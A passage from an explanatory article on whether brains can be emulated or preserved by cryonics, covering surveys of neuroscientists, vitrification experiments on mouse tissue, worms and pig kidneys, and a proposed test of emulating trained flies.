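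Readers discussing *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagreed over the central question of whether an imperfect copy of a brain would work. One pointed out that artificial neural networks still work after engineers delete some of their connections or round off their numbers, and argued that brains should tolerate errors too because they evolved to work in much noisier conditions. Another answered that rounding errors are random and tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a chemical could push the whole brain in the same direction. For example, LSD can transform a person's experience for hours, though perhaps only a millionth of a gram reaches the brain. The first reader replied that LSD's effects show up even in small samples of neurons, so researchers could detect and correct such an error.

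I think the reply works for chemicals that researchers already know to look for, but not for undiscovered ones. The brain's learning rules are also a problem, because they describe how synapses will change, and a scan shows only a single moment. A copy with the right wiring but no learning rules might recognise people the original knew but be unable to remember anyone it met later.

The detail a copy needs also depends on what it is supposed to preserve. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet the worms behave much alike, so many details seem not to matter for behaviour that all worms share. The successes with flies also concern shared behaviour, namely responses that nearly every fly is born with. But a person who wants to survive as an emulation needs the copy to preserve the details that differ between people.

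In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent thought long-term memories depend mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But the median respondent put the chance that anyone could build an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain at about 40 per cent. The median dates for emulations were 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a person. Respondents had little to base the later dates on, but even 2045 is beyond the near term.

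Sandberg and Bostrom anticipated Cannon's reply to the complexity brake but accept that researchers would still have to understand the brain's parts. Research on the worm suggests that even these parts are hard to understand.

### What cooling can preserve

People who sign up for cryonics hope that a cold brain will keep whatever makes them who they are until doctors can revive it or someone can emulate it. In ordinary freezing, ice crystals rupture cells. Cryonics organisations therefore try to vitrify the brain, replacing much of its water with antifreeze chemicals so that it sets like glass.

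One milestone is preserving a brain's structure. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving a whole mammalian brain well enough for researchers to trace its wiring. A team at the American company 21st Century Medicine won with a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. But the team first pumped in a fixative that bonds proteins together, and no known treatment could make such a brain work again. The method could therefore suit someone who hopes for emulation rather than revival in the same body.

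Researchers have also recovered some function from brain tissue that they vitrified without a fixative, as Alexander German and colleagues report in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. BBC Science Focus' *We’re closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* explains that the team kept thin slices of mouse hippocampus, a memory region, at −150°C for between ten minutes and seven days. After rewarming, the neurons fired and signalled to one another. They could also still strengthen the connections they used often, which most neuroscientists consider the basis of learning. The researchers found short-term recovery in the hippocampus even after vitrifying the whole brain.

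This result is impressive, but it shows that the tissue could still learn, not that it had kept what the mouse already knew. The best evidence on whether existing memories survive comes from worms. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that worms trained to respond to a smell still did so after vitrification and revival. But these worms are only about a millimetre long, so they cool and warm almost evenly, unlike a human brain.

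The third milestone is preserving whole organs. Nautilus' *Can the brain survive cryonic sleep* reports that rat kidneys, which researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted in 2023, were the first vitrified organs to work normally afterwards. In October 2026 researchers there announced results with pig kidneys, which are similar in size to human ones. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Pig Kidneys Frozen for Months Rewarmed and Functioning* (2026), they filled each kidney with antifreeze and tiny particles of iron oxide, cooled it to −150°C and stored it for months, in one case for more than a year. An electromagnetic field then heated the particles, which warmed the organ evenly. After transplant, the kidneys produced urine, but the researchers have not shown that the kidneys can keep a pig alive for long.

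The result could be excellent for transplant patients, since an ordinary donor kidney lasts at most 36 hours, according to *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year* (Phelan, 2026). It is much weaker evidence for cryonics. A pig's kidney weighs about 100 grams and a human brain more than ten times as much, so a brain would be harder to warm evenly. One healthy kidney can also do the work of another, but a person's memories depend on the particular arrangement of that person's brain, so a rewarmed brain could have healthy cells and still have lost those memories.

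No experiment has shown that a mammal remembers anything after researchers vitrify and rewarm its brain. The experiments on mice and pigs also began with fresh, healthy tissue, whereas cryonics begins after a person is legally dead, sometimes after hours without oxygen. Nobody recorded the neural activity of the people now in storage, so anyone who later emulated them could check the copy only against their writings and their friends' accounts. The milestone to look for is a rat that remembers a maze it learned before its brain was vitrified for a week, and nobody is close to achieving that.

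Even a perfect copy would leave open whether the person had survived. Sandberg and Bostrom make survival the last of their levels of success and set it aside as a philosophical question. If a technician ran two identical emulations of the same woman, both would remember her childhood and claim to be her. They could not both be right in the ordinary sense, because they would be two people, and no scan could show which, if either, she had become.

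### A test with trained flies

Sandberg and Bostrom also suggested training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation shows what the animal learned, a test that researchers could run much sooner. Flies would be a good choice because they can learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. They store this kind of memory mainly in the mushroom bodies, two parts of the brain with roughly 5,000 neurons in total. At $100 per neuron, mapping the mushroom bodies would cost about $500,000 per fly.

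One team would train each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, chosen by a coin toss. Without knowing the results of the tosses, a second team would build a model from each fly's scan, expose it to both smells and see which one it avoided. The chance of guessing all ten correctly would be 1 in 1,024. The second team should also run each model with its wiring scrambled, a check that the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley recommended in comments to The Transmitter after the worm-and-fly experiment. If the scrambled models did just as well, the wiring would not explain the success.

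Passing the test would be the first good evidence that a scan can capture what an individual animal learned, and it could happen well before 2036. Human emulation would still not be a near-term prospect, because a person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly. But if the models kept failing even with excellent scans, the missing memories would probably be stored in chemistry that electron microscopes do not show, and a wiring map alone would not be enough to copy a person.
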